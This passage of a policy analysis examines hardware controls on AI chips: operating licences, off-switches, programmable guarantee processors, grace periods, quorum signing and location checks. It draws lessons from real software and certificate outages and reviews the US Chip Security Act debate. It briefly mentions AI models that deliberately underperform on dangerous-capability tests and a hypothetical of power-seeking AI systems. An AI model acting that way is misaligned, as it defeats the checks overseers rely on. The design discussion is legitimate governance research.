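SoftBank ended the outage by going back to an older software version. On an AI chip, rollback protection would block this repair if the manufacturer had advanced the ratchet at any time in those nine months.

A chip that stops because of an expired certificate should report the expiry in plain terms, through a channel that doesn't depend on the certificate. This inexpensive safeguard could shorten the delay in finding the cause. VMware's software reported its failure more clearly than Ericsson's did, since its log recorded that the product had expired and included advice to check the clock.

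A machine can keep working after its certificates expire. The certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 for Secure Boot on PCs began to expire in June 2026. PC firmware generally keeps accepting programs signed before a certificate expired, so a PC that misses the replacement certificates can still start. But it can't receive some later security fixes for the start-up process, so its protection weakens over time. This approach disrupts lawful owners less than Ericsson's, but it would not suit an operating licence, which is meant to stop working when it expires.

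### Drives and controllers in data centers

In November 2019 the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers that a firmware fault would disable some of its solid-state drives after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. Neither the drive nor its data could then be recovered, so owners had to install corrected firmware before that point. Data centers often keep copies of data on several drives, but HPE warned that drives installed together would probably fail at almost the same time.

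32,768 is one more than the largest value a signed 16-bit counter can hold, which suggests that the drive's hour counter overflowed. A usage meter on an AI chip would also be a counter. Petrie's sample licence of 10^15 clock cycles needs a counter of at least 50 bits. At Petrie's assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second, a 64-bit counter would take about 344 years to overflow. The fault is therefore easy to avoid, but only if designers check every counter in the system, including minor ones.

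A control can also disable a data center without damaging any hardware. On 20 October 2026, part of Google's cloud in Britain failed after a cable fault cut off its main electricity supply. The site had a second supply, but staff had disconnected it for repairs. An automatic controller should then have started the diesel generators, but it did not, because its sensor for the second supply was on the grid side of the open circuit breaker and still detected voltage.

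The site also had a standby controller, but it ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so it failed in the same way. When staff tried to switch the supply remotely, the controller blocked the command. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the power cut. Staff restored power to the computers another 80 minutes later by switching the site to a standby supply, but the main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes by Google's count, because many storage devices had lost power abruptly and had to recover.

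Although this controller had nothing to do with regulating computation, it is a useful comparison because a wrong reading caused it to reject a correct instruction from the people on site.

### Common features of the outages

| Case | Layer | Trigger | Scale | Duration | Failure mode | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware, 2008 | Licence | Date on the server's clock | Servers with Update 2 or a related patch | About 18 hours in California, if the patch was on time | Closed for starting and moving virtual machines | New software |
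| Ericsson, 2018 | Certificate | Expiry date | 30.6 million lines at SoftBank, and carriers in 11 countries | 4 hours 25 minutes at SoftBank | Closed | Return to older software |
| HPE drives, 2019 warning | Firmware | Hours of operation | Some models of server drive | Permanent | Bricked | Update before failure, or replacement |
| Google, December 2020 | Metering | End of a grace period | Google services that need a login | About 50 minutes | Closed | Quota enforcement turned off |
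| Google, June 2025 | Metering and policy | Blank fields in a policy | Google's cloud worldwide | About 3 hours | Closed for new requests | Check bypassed |
| Google, February 2026 | Safety filter | Configuration change | Gemini models on Vertex AI | 1 hour 58 minutes | Overload errors | Return to the earlier configuration |
| Google, October 2026 | Power control | Cable fault and a misleading sensor reading | One zone, with effects on its neighbors | 6 hours 8 minutes | Generators did not start | Manual switch to another supply |

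Four of the seven faults depended on the passage of time. Staged rollout, the best general safeguard in the CrowdStrike case, does not work well against such faults because servers updated on different days still reach an expiry date together. SoftBank saw no sign of its problem during nine months of normal operation. Engineers can find these faults by running the software with its clock set past every date it contains. A governance stack would have many such dates, in its licences, certificates and any grace periods.

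A usage limit, as in Petrie's firmware design, is somewhat safer than a fixed expiry date, because chips that started at different times or did different amounts of work would stop at different times. Chips in one synchronized job would still reach the limit together, like HPE's drives.

Geographically separate backups also failed because they shared the same fault. Google's regional policy databases held identical data and SoftBank's two centers ran identical software, so distance did not protect them. A licence issuer with servers on three continents would be no better protected if all of them loaded a faulty list of chips within seconds.

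Several repairs were slow because they relied on something the fault had disabled. GitLab could not log in to report that logins were failing, Google could not use its status page to announce an outage, and VMware's customers could not move virtual machines off the servers that needed patching. A governed chip would have the same problem if it needed a valid licence to install an update that repaired the licence check. Designers could avoid this by letting an unlicensed chip perform a few functions, such as installing signed firmware, reporting its errors and receiving a new licence.

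The off switches in Google's quota systems ended the two quota outages much sooner than VMware's new software could have ended its customers' problems. A regulator could not give every owner such a switch, but it could keep one for itself, such as an emergency licence that lets all chips of a certain model run for a few days. The key that signs these licences would be more valuable to thieves than an ordinary licence key, so it would need at least as much protection.

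These cases also give a rough guide to how long a grace period should be. Apart from the HPE drives, the longest any of these faults went unrepaired was about 35 hours, for a VMware customer in Sydney. A chip that kept running normally for two days after a failed check would have outlasted all the faults except HPE's. The grace period would have to cover faults in the chip's own licence check as well as outages at the issuer, since VMware's fault was in the software on the customer's server.

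Shorter grace periods have ended before staff could fix the fault. On 9 December 2020, five days before the quota failure, part of Google's network in Britain lost the system that manages its connections. It ran without that system for several minutes and then cut off a whole zone. The outage lasted one hour and 24 minutes in total (Google, 2020). Similarly, the batteries at the British data center in 2026 held enough power to cover a normal generator start, but not enough for staff to work out why the generator had not started.

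### Selection and missing denominators

These cases have the same selection problem as the CrowdStrike outage, since companies publish reports about failures that customers noticed, not about certificates they renewed on time. The cases therefore show that each kind of control can stop lawful users, and how, but not how often this happens.

The published cases also make failures look larger and rarer than they probably are, because a false lockout that stops one customer for ten minutes rarely leads to a public report. Most of the explanations come from the company at fault. Google is unusually frank about missing safeguards in its reports, but Ericsson's statement on the day of its outage gave little more than the cause and an apology.

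Mandatory reporting solves part of this problem. Japanese law requires telecommunications companies to report accidents above a certain size. For voice services that carry emergency calls, an accident counts as serious if it lasts at least an hour and affects at least 30,000 users. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *電気通信サービスの事故発生状況（平成30年度）* (2019) lists four serious accidents in the year to March 2019, plus 6,180 smaller ones with detailed reports and 62,240 with simplified reports. The year before also had four serious accidents.

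Those figures can be used to estimate how often Japanese networks have serious accidents, which the SoftBank case alone could not provide. They can't be used to calculate the failure rate of certificates, because the ministry's totals do not include certificates that companies renewed without trouble. A chip regulator would know how many licences it had issued, so if it required owners to report every false lockout, it could publish the failure rate of its own system.

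## What chip governance design studies say about failure

No regulator has issued an operating licence for an AI chip, so there is no failure rate for licensed chips. The closest substitute is a small group of design papers, which cover what a chip should do when its licence lapses, the issuer is offline, a meter miscounts or a sensor wrongly detects tampering. They leave several of these questions open. The main ideas date from 2024, when RAND, CNAS and James Petrie each published a version of chip licensing. Two years later, Ansari's survey still found no working prototype, so the papers describe only how a chip is meant to behave.

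### Chips that stop by default

In the off-switch paper, Petrie explains that a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in an unknown place if its holder has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. The off-switch is therefore a deadman's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. Other licensing designs work the same way. This creates their main availability problem, because a chip cannot detect whether a smuggler has cut the connection or a lawful owner's regulator has had a server failure.

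In the off-switch design, thousands of security blocks each hold a usage allowance. Licences last for days so that chips can keep running if the connection breaks. If staff can't restore the connection in that time, Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying the requests and licences on storage devices. Each request sends only about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, but Petrie expects some operators to worry about leaks, especially in data centers with no outside connection.

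A false tamper alarm would have fairly mild consequences in this design. Petrie suggests circuits that detect certain physical attacks and reset the block's allowance, so after a false alarm the owner would need a new licence but not a new chip. The paper also suggests duplicate allowance counters to make tampering harder. Petrie does not explain what a block should do if an ordinary fault makes two counters disagree, or how an owner could recover a chip with one faulty block.

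Having thousands of blocks protects the regulator because a smuggler would have to defeat them all without damaging the chip, but it also means the owner needs every block to work. Random hardware faults in the blocks would probably still be rare. During Meta's Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs caused about 167 interruptions per million chip-days. The 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of the chip, so if they failed at the same rate per unit area as the rest of it, they would add fewer than one interruption per million chip-days. A design error in the blocks is more worrying because every chip would have it. Petrie acknowledges that such flaws could stop lawful use and expects chipmakers to manage the risk as they do for other ready-made circuits.

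Petrie also recommends building several types of block into each chip, so that one vulnerability could not unlock it. But an error in any one type could then stop the chip for its owner. One type would permanently write a bit for each licence it used, and Petrie allows 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. Daily renewals would use 1,825 of them, leaving 175 for restarts, or about one every ten days. A chip that restarted more often, or stayed in service longer, could run out of bits and never accept another licence.

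The regulator's public key would be part of the circuit, which would prevent anyone from misconfiguring it but also from replacing it. If the signing key were stolen, the firmware design would require an update to every chip, but these chips would accept licences signed with it until their owners scrapped them. Petrie proposes limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips. The paper cites other researchers' compact signature-checking circuits but reports no prototype of a complete block.

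CNAS specifies less about how its proposed security module would behave in a failure. Either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the module's licences, but the published summary gives no grace period, reset procedure or response to a false alarm. CNAS adds that governments need not use the mechanisms as soon as they are built into chips. Installing them early would let regulators respond quickly to new threats, but it would also leave enforcement code unused for years. Both the CrowdStrike outage and Google's outage of June 2025 began when new data activated code that had never run in practice.

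In a report that grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, O'Gara and colleagues treat the severity of a licence lapse as a design choice. A throttle could remove all of a chip's functions or only one, such as memory transfers, or it could just slow a function. They leave open how much work each licence should allow, who should issue it and how licence checks could work across hundreds of thousands of chips.

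They also warn about false alarms from tamper-responsive enclosures, which are sealed cases that react when someone tries to open them. Even if false alarms were rare for any one chip, they could disrupt a cluster of thousands. For example, if each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave one false alarm every thousand years, the cluster would have about two a week. The harm would depend on the response. O'Gara and colleagues list options ranging from deleting a key the chip needs for startup to physically destroying the chip. An enclosure could also lengthen outages by keeping technicians from repairing ordinary hardware faults.

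### Programmable guarantees

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A processor beside the AI chip would check whether the chip's work complied with rules that decision-makers chose and could change "without retooling the hardware". The design also had to ensure that nobody could bypass the check without leaving the chip permanently inoperable.

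*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, between the chip and the outside world. It can read everything that enters or leaves the chip, and it can encrypt and sign the chip's output. It can just help the owner prove claims, or it can enforce rules. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

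A chip of this kind could depend on regular updates even if it needed no licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months, for example, or else block the chip. Three months would leave ample time to fix a server outage, but over a five-year life each chip would have to accept about 20 updates, any of which could carry a fault to the whole fleet. The update interval is also programmable, so setting it wrongly could stop chips that were up to date the day before. A minimum interval fixed in hardware would prevent this, but it would also limit how quickly a regulator could force an urgent patch.

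The response to tampering is milder than in the memo. The enclosure would wipe the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs the chip's claims, and permanently disabling the chip would be optional. If a false alarm triggered only the wipe, the hardware would survive but could no longer sign claims about itself. If the rules required signed claims, the chip would be unusable until someone installed new keys, possibly at the factory.

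Petrie and colleagues propose a good safeguard against mass bricking, which is to keep the tamper-response system completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger a tamper response remotely. An attacker who took over the firmware could still block chips, but could not use the enclosures to destroy them.

All of the chip's traffic passes through the guarantee processor, so a crash could cut the chip off even if the owner used the processor only for reporting. The design also lets one guarantee processor manage several chips in a shared enclosure, so a single crash could cut off all of them.

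More complex rules bring failures unrelated to licences. Under one possible rule, a chip would stop if it could not verify that it was near a trusted landmark, so an outage at the landmark could stop lawful chips. Another rule would halt a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities, so an error in the test could end a lawful run even if all the hardware was working correctly. Petrie and colleagues consider making such tests robust against deliberate underperformance a very difficult open problem.

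Some rules work without anyone's continuing approval. The companion volume on international governance, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguishes agreements based on verification or fixed rulesets from discretionary enforcement, which could supplement either. Petrie and colleagues class operating licences as discretionary. A fixed limit on the number of connected chips would keep working if every regulator went offline, whereas a licence would eventually lapse. Their baseline rules include "irrevocably allowed workloads". If a hospital's diagnostic model were one of these, a licensing dispute should not be able to stop it.

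### Licensing a deployed agent

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies licensing to AI agents already in use. It presents a mathematical model, not a chip design. Periodically, the people an agent affects contribute a special currency for or against its continued operation. Each side's support is the square of the sum of its contributions' square roots, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who contribute 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 produces only 36. If net support is high enough, the agent receives a signed licence with a compute budget, up to a separately certified safety limit.

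The hardware halts when the licence expires or the budget runs out. Until then, the agent must be able to do everything without contacting the issuer, which protects it from short outages. Chandra and colleagues also let the designer require more net support to start an agent than to keep it running. If the thresholds were 60 and 40, an agent that started with net support of 64 would keep running at 45. The gap keeps small changes in opinion from repeatedly stopping and restarting the agent.

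In the model, though, each licence ends when the next decision is due, so if counting the contributions or signing the new licence took an extra day, the agent would be down for a day. Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt be a pause for review with due process, not an instant kill switch. The issuer would then have to extend the old licence during the review, because the hardware would otherwise stop the agent when the licence expired.

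They describe existing hardware mechanisms as prototypes of the enforcement they need, which is more optimistic than Ansari's assessment. Their proofs concern contributors' incentives and do not address whether the hardware would stay available to lawful users.

| Design | When permission lapses | When the issuer is unreachable | After a false tamper alarm | Who controls permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
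| CNAS security module | The chip stops | No grace period in the summary | Not covered in the summary | Manufacturer or regulator |
| Firmware licence | The chip does no work | Stored licences keep it running | The owner may lose the remaining allowance | Regulator |
| Off-switch blocks | The chip stops | It runs for days, unless it loses power | The allowance returns to zero | One authoriser or several together |
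| FlexHEG | The chip stops after a missed update | It runs until the next update is due | It loses its keys and may stop for good | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states |
| Licence for a deployed agent | The device stops | It runs until the licence ends | Depends on the hardware | Whoever holds the signing key |

### Simple mechanisms and adaptable ones

The narrow approach uses as little machinery as possible. Petrie presents the firmware design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* as a minimal version of licensing. By Petrie's account, existing chips could potentially support it within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, includes a scheme to install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers. According to the report, it would be possible to verify rules on data-center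 AI within a few years if governments made a serious effort. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest running monitoring and enforcement on small trusted components, so designers have fewer parts to defend.

Supporters of programmable designs answer that nobody knows which rules will be necessary. Petrie and colleagues want rules that can change as the technology develops, because outdated or ineffective regulations would otherwise accumulate. They make the design open source so that rival states can inspect it. They concede that early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules.

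A small circuit is easier to check than a programmable processor, but engineers can't repair it in a chip already in use, so the owner can't get its errors corrected. Engineers can update a programmable processor if it still works well enough to install the update, but the update can introduce new errors.

A simple mechanism can also have very broad effects, as when a lapsed licence halts the whole chip. The programmable design could require a licence only for computations above a certain size, so a lapse would block large training runs but let smaller jobs continue. The processor would then have to detect which chips were working together and measure how much they had computed, which would account for much of the added complexity.

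The safest compromise is probably to keep the part that can stop a chip small and fixed, and to handle changing rules in a separate reporting system. A new rule then could not stop a chip automatically. Regulators would have to read the reports and decide whether to renew the licence. This loss of flexibility seems acceptable for export controls, where the main question is who has the chip, but it would be harder to accept in an agreement between states that do not trust each other's regulators.

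### Remedies and what each adds

Offline licences are the simplest protection against a failed server, but they require code to read licence files and a permanent record of used licences, and they create a risk of stockpiling. The off-switch design's random numbers provide stronger protection against reuse, but they also make stored licences useless after a restart, which removes some of the protection against outages.

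A 30-day licence with a seven-day grace period keeps a chip running no longer than a 37-day licence would. Unlike the longer licence, the grace period can warn the owner that renewal has failed, but only if the chip reports the failure and somebody reads the report. The chip also needs a second timer and a rule to stop owners from repeatedly triggering the grace period, and both could have bugs.

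Having several issuers can protect against outages or against theft, depending on how many must sign. Petrie suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the signing keys. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* parties, *n* − *k* of them can be offline without stopping renewals, and a thief needs *k* keys to forge one. Requiring one more signature therefore means that a thief must steal one more key, but also that one fewer party can be offline. The last column of this table assumes that each of five parties is independently unavailable 1% of the time.

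| Signatures needed | Parties that can be offline | Keys a thief needs | Time per year without enough signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 | 1 | Under a second |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | About 5 minutes |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 5 | About 18 days |

Requiring three of the five parties to sign looks like the best balance, but this depends on their being independent. If they all ran the same signing software, one bug could stop all five. In an agreement between states, refusing to sign would have the same effect as being offline, so requiring all five signatures would let any one government stop every chip by withholding its own. Chandra and colleagues are right to call custody of the signing key a basic assumption of the system rather than an implementation detail.

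Throttling lets lawful users continue at reduced speed but gives the same benefit to violators. Suppose a chip ran at half speed for seven days after its licence expired and then stopped. A lawful owner would gain a week to solve the problem, and a diverted chip would do another 3.5 days' worth of full-speed work. If the throttle limited only communication between chips, a customer service model on a single server might be unaffected while a large training run stopped. Either version needs extra control circuits, and a bug in them could slow a chip with a valid licence. That slowdown might be harder to diagnose than a complete stop.

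CNAS proposes relying on the mechanisms first in less hostile settings, then extending them to exports where owners have more reason to cheat. This would test their resistance to tampering gradually. To limit the damage from a bad update, manufacturers would also have to send each update to a small share of chips first. Verifiers would then have to accept two firmware versions until the remaining chips were updated.

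The design in Petrie's off-switch paper needs at least part of a recovery mode for locked chips, although the paper does not describe one. Every chip starts with no allowance and must be able to request its first licence. This requirement conflicts with the paper's recommendation of an audit to confirm that security blocks control every data path. If the blocks controlled the path that carries licences, a chip could never start. Designers would have to leave that path open and prevent its use for ordinary computing.

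### Continuity against speed of enforcement

All these remedies have the same limit, because a chip that keeps running when its lawful owner cannot reach the issuer will also keep running for a smuggler who never contacts the issuer. In the earlier example, where chips renew their 30-day licences when seven days remain, lawful chips survive an issuer outage of up to seven days. But if the regulator discovers that a chip has been diverted and decides to refuse its next renewal, the chip can still run for between seven and 30 days, or 18.5 on average.

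A diverted chip can keep running for at least as long as lawful chips can run without the issuer, whatever the renewal schedule. A good schedule can make these two times nearly equal, but it requires more frequent renewals.

| Licence length | Days left at renewal | Outage that lawful chips survive | Time left to a diverted chip | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 | 30 days | 30 to 90 days | 6 |
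| 30 days | 7 | 7 days | 7 to 30 days | 16 |
| 8 days | 7 | 7 days | 7 to 8 days | 365 |
| 3 days | 2 | 2 days | 2 to 3 days | 365 |

An eight-day licence that chips renew every day protects lawful owners just as well as the 30-day one and stops diverted chips much sooner. However, the issuer has to sign 23 times as many licences, which makes it harder to keep the signing key offline. Mistakes also spread faster. If the issuer sent out faulty licences for 78 minutes, the length of time CrowdStrike's bad file was available, they would reach about 5.4% of chips, compared with 0.24% under the 30-day schedule.

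Whether the faster stop is worth this depends partly on how much computing a smuggler would gain before the chips stop. The 2,400 chips in CNAS's example of a shell company in Malaysia would provide 44,400 chip-days in 18.5 days. That is about 5% of what Meta's Llama 3 run used in the 54 days for which Meta reported interruptions, which was up to 885,000 chip-days. With eight-day licences, the smuggler's chips would run for 7.5 days on average and provide about 2%. A state that diverted 100,000 chips would gain far more from the same delay.

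The delay in discovering a diversion probably matters more than the length of the licence. If the regulator took 90 days to notice, a diverted chip would run for an average of 108.5 days under the 30-day schedule and 97.5 under the eight-day one, a reduction of only 10%. Short licences become much more effective if every renewal requires proof of the chip's location, because a diverted chip would then fail its next renewal. But a mistake in the location check would stop lawful chips just as quickly.

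Licences that allow a certain amount of use, as in Petrie's firmware design, limit how much a diverted chip can compute but not when, so a smuggler could leave the chip idle and use the allowance months later. A regulator concerned about the total amount of computation might accept this, but one that needed all unauthorised work to stop by a certain date would need a design that includes a clock.

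Petrie describes a case in which a leading AI company discovers that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. A government would want to stop that work within hours, so even a three-day licence would expire too late. But the government could order lawful data centers to halt without relying on the licence, because it knows where they are. The licence would matter for owners who disobeyed or could not be found. A delay of several days for that smaller group is easier to justify than renewing licences so often that short server outages could disrupt every lawful data center.

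For export controls, a margin of two to seven days seems reasonable. Two days would have outlasted every repairable fault in the licensing, metering and certificate cases of 2008 to 2026. Seven days would allow for something worse, such as a cyberattack on the issuer.

### Tests for a prototype

Engineers testing a prototype would need to inject faults and check whether it stops a lawful chip or lets a chip run without permission.

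| Injected fault | What the owner needs | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails while the chip is recording a licence | The licence remains usable | The chip cannot count it twice |
| The clock and the meter disagree | A clear error and time to fix it | The owner gains only a limited amount of use |
| A signed licence contains a blank or oversized field | The chip rejects it and keeps the last good one | The chip does not run on the faulty licence |
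| Heat or vibration sets off a tamper sensor | Staff can restore the chip | The chip signs no claims until someone has checked it |
| One security block fails | The chip reports which block failed | The other blocks keep enforcing the licence |

Some of this work could begin without a chip manufacturer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing certain protections on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This would suit the licence logic but be less useful for tamper sensors, because most existing research on physical protection concerns low-power devices such as smartcards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs intensive cooling. They also recommend formally verifying the most security-critical components, though they doubt this is possible for every component in all circumstances.

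CNAS recommends outside attack exercises, rewards for reporting vulnerabilities and a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. The organisers should pay for flaws that let someone stop a lawful chip as well as for ways around the controls, because researchers might otherwise concentrate on evasion and neglect outage risks.

Recovery drills would test the people and organisations around the chip. A trial data center could cut its power and restart every chip from a zero allowance, disconnect from the issuer for longer than the renewal margin, and replace a signing key as if it had been stolen. The regulator could also refuse one owner's valid renewal request and measure how long the appeal takes. The important figure in each drill is the time until the last lawful chip works again, because one missing chip can hold up a synchronized job. Some drills should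 take place at night, with staff who did not design the system.

The trial should also measure false lockouts during ordinary use. Engineers could first run the checks without enforcement and record each time a chip would have stopped, then turn enforcement on for part of the cluster. They would need to count lockouts from licences, meters, firmware and tamper sensors separately, since the remedies differ. The trial would need 10,000 chips running for 300 days to show a rate below one lockout per million chip-days. If each chip's enclosure gave one false tamper alarm in a thousand years, a trial of that size would produce about eight, enough to start investigating what triggers them and how many of the affected chips technicians can restore.

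## Statements by industry, security groups and legislators, and the pending US law

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on AI chip controls, would require a way to check that AI chips sent abroad have not ended up in countries such as China. It would not by itself require an operating licence or an off-switch. A bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

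Chipmakers, security groups and campaigners have argued about the bill ever since. The critics' best arguments are about controls that could disable a chip, while supporters mostly defend checks that only report a chip's location. Nearly everyone involved has money, influence or a policy goal at stake.

### Objections to controls that can stop a chip

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer set out the company's position in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post argues that a built-in way to disable GPUs remotely would be a single point of failure that attackers could learn to use, and that owners could never remove it if it were part of the hardware. Nvidia says good security relies on several layers, so that one flaw cannot shut down a system. It also points out that governments and industry worked quickly to remove Spectre and Meltdown, two processor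 vulnerabilities found by researchers, and sees no sense in creating new ones on purpose.

This is a strong argument against a hardware kill switch, and it fits the evidence on shared faults and stolen keys. But Nvidia already restricts its own products in milder ways. The H100 will not start if its firmware fails a signature check, and Nvidia's virtual GPU software slows down a virtual machine that cannot get a licence. Nvidia therefore accepts some restrictions that customers do not control, but objects to more extensive controls that a government could demand.

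The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, makes the most detailed security case against mandatory chip mechanisms. It argues that American and allied governments buy the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in a mechanism could use it against them too. The attacker might be able to locate sensitive systems or disable them. If the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure and had no backup, people could die. Old chips would still have the flaw after manufacturers had moved on to newer designs.

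The center bases its kill-switch warning on section 4(b) of the original Senate bill, which directed two departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It also cites the licensing ideas that RAND and CNAS published in 2024, and the Clipper chip's failed access check. It concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch on their products. This conclusion is too strong, because section 4(b) only required a study and the bill included neither RAND's design nor CNAS's. The center has better support for its further claim that policymakers might later require kill switches, given recent advocacy for the idea.

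Chinese authorities have also questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the American tracking proposals seem to have prompted the questions, and that Nvidia answered with its statement that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. The questions are not evidence of a flaw. China wants its companies to rely less on foreign chips, so its government benefits from doubts about American ones.

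The episode shows that a control can reduce a manufacturer's sales even if it never malfunctions. According to Transformer, Nvidia regards suspicion of backdoors and suspicion of tracking as the same problem because both make foreign customers less willing to buy. This gives the company a commercial reason to oppose location checks, even though its security argument is about kill switches.

### The dispute over location checks

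Nvidia was reportedly more critical of location checks in private. According to former staff members who spoke to the news site Semafor, Nvidia representatives told congressional staff in 2025 that chip tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, and the company's lobbyists warned that it would create cyber vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarises Semafor's report.

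Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, remembers a different answer. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, but he has also worked as a physicist and designed computer chips.

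The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026. It objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). The association did not say which part might be infeasible or what kind of vulnerability it feared.

The association and other industry groups raised more specific objections in a joint letter to Congress in July 2025. They argued that nobody had tested location checks on a worldwide scale and asked for a full technical review before any mandate. They also pointed out that many data centers are "air-gapped", meaning they have no outside connection through which a chip could answer a ping. All of these groups represent companies that would bear the costs, but their request for testing is still reasonable.

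The CAIS Action Fund, which is linked to the Center for AI Safety and campaigns for the bill, replies to most of these objections in *The Chip Security Act*. It describes a ping check that locates a chip to within about 50 miles. A software update could add this check to existing chips, and a chip that moved to another country would keep working as before. Prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100. The fund considers the demand for global testing circular because the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the test.

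The fund is right that a ping does not give anyone the power to switch off a chip. But its claim that the check "could not affect chip operation" goes too far, because software can cause unintended harm. CrowdStrike's faulty update was only gathering information when it crashed millions of computers, and a flaw in Nvidia's usage monitor could slow other work on a server. The fund's claim that a software check introduces no new hardware vulnerabilities is more defensible, but it does not cover software vulnerabilities.

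Slow networks could also cause limited false alarms. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 50 miles and back, so each extra millisecond of delay means the chip could be up to 93 miles further from the server. Congestion therefore makes the chip's location less certain, but a slow response cannot prove that a chip in Malaysia is in China. The likely error is failing to confirm a lawful chip's location, and the harm depends on how the regulator responds.

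Supporters have also compared the costs of different checks. Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that pings and physical inspections are the two best ways to verify a chip's location. Pings were better value, and the most effective system would probably combine them with a few inspections. CSET has no obvious commercial stake, but its finding concerns value for money in enforcing export rules and does not settle whether ping software would add security holes.

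An estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another research group, suggests that the checks would be cheap. Transformer reports that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which employs James Petrie, the designer of the firmware licence and the off-switch.

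Some supporters would profit directly. GeoComply, which sells location-verification technology, co-published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* with ASF. The paper predicts that location verification will become the main way of complying with the Act.

### Which claims concern which mechanism

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claims about reporting are separated from those about stopping chips.

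| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of mechanism | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote off-switch gives attackers a way to stop lawful chips | Nvidia, Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Restricting | Well, by analogy with other privileged code |
| Location checks cannot disable a chip | CAIS Action Fund | Reporting | True of their purpose, but a bug could still crash a server |
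| Location checks open up vulnerabilities | Nvidia's lobbyists, Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Reporting | Plausible for leaks and crashes, but without a specific example |
| Tracking chips may be infeasible | SIA | Reporting | Poorly for connected data centers, since working versions exist |
| Location checks are easy to fool | Nvidia's representatives, Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Reporting | Unresolved, and a problem for the regulator more than for lawful owners |

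Nvidia's blog post and the CAIS Action Fund's reply are compatible on most points. Nvidia approves of optional software that the customer controls, and the fund quotes this passage to defend pings. They differ mainly on whether the software is optional, because the Act would make some form of check compulsory. Owners could then no longer uninstall a faulty program, which is the simplest remedy.

Nvidia's post mentions GPUs in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, but the 2026 text of the Act covers only products designed or marketed for data centers. The Act would therefore not require a location check for an MRI scanner, though it could still affect a hospital that rented computing from a data center.

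### The text of 28 June 2026

In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the Act's sponsors, proposed adding a revised version of the Act to the annual defense bill. His text gives the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names.

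The pending US law does not require a mechanism on the chip. The Secretary can accept regular inspections, written confirmation from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, pings, or other methods. The bill calls the written confirmations "attestations", although no chip signs them. Inspections and written confirmations add no code, so they create no new way to attack or stop a chip, and air-gapped data centers could use them. But according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, smugglers have fooled inspectors with non-working replica servers. This gives the Secretary a reason to prefer pings.

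Nothing in this section of the pending US law "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or function, including kill switches and geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). The same applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

The CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but this overstates the wording. A law that does not direct an official to do something does not necessarily prohibit it. A ban would state that the Secretary may not require such mechanisms. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes an earlier draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

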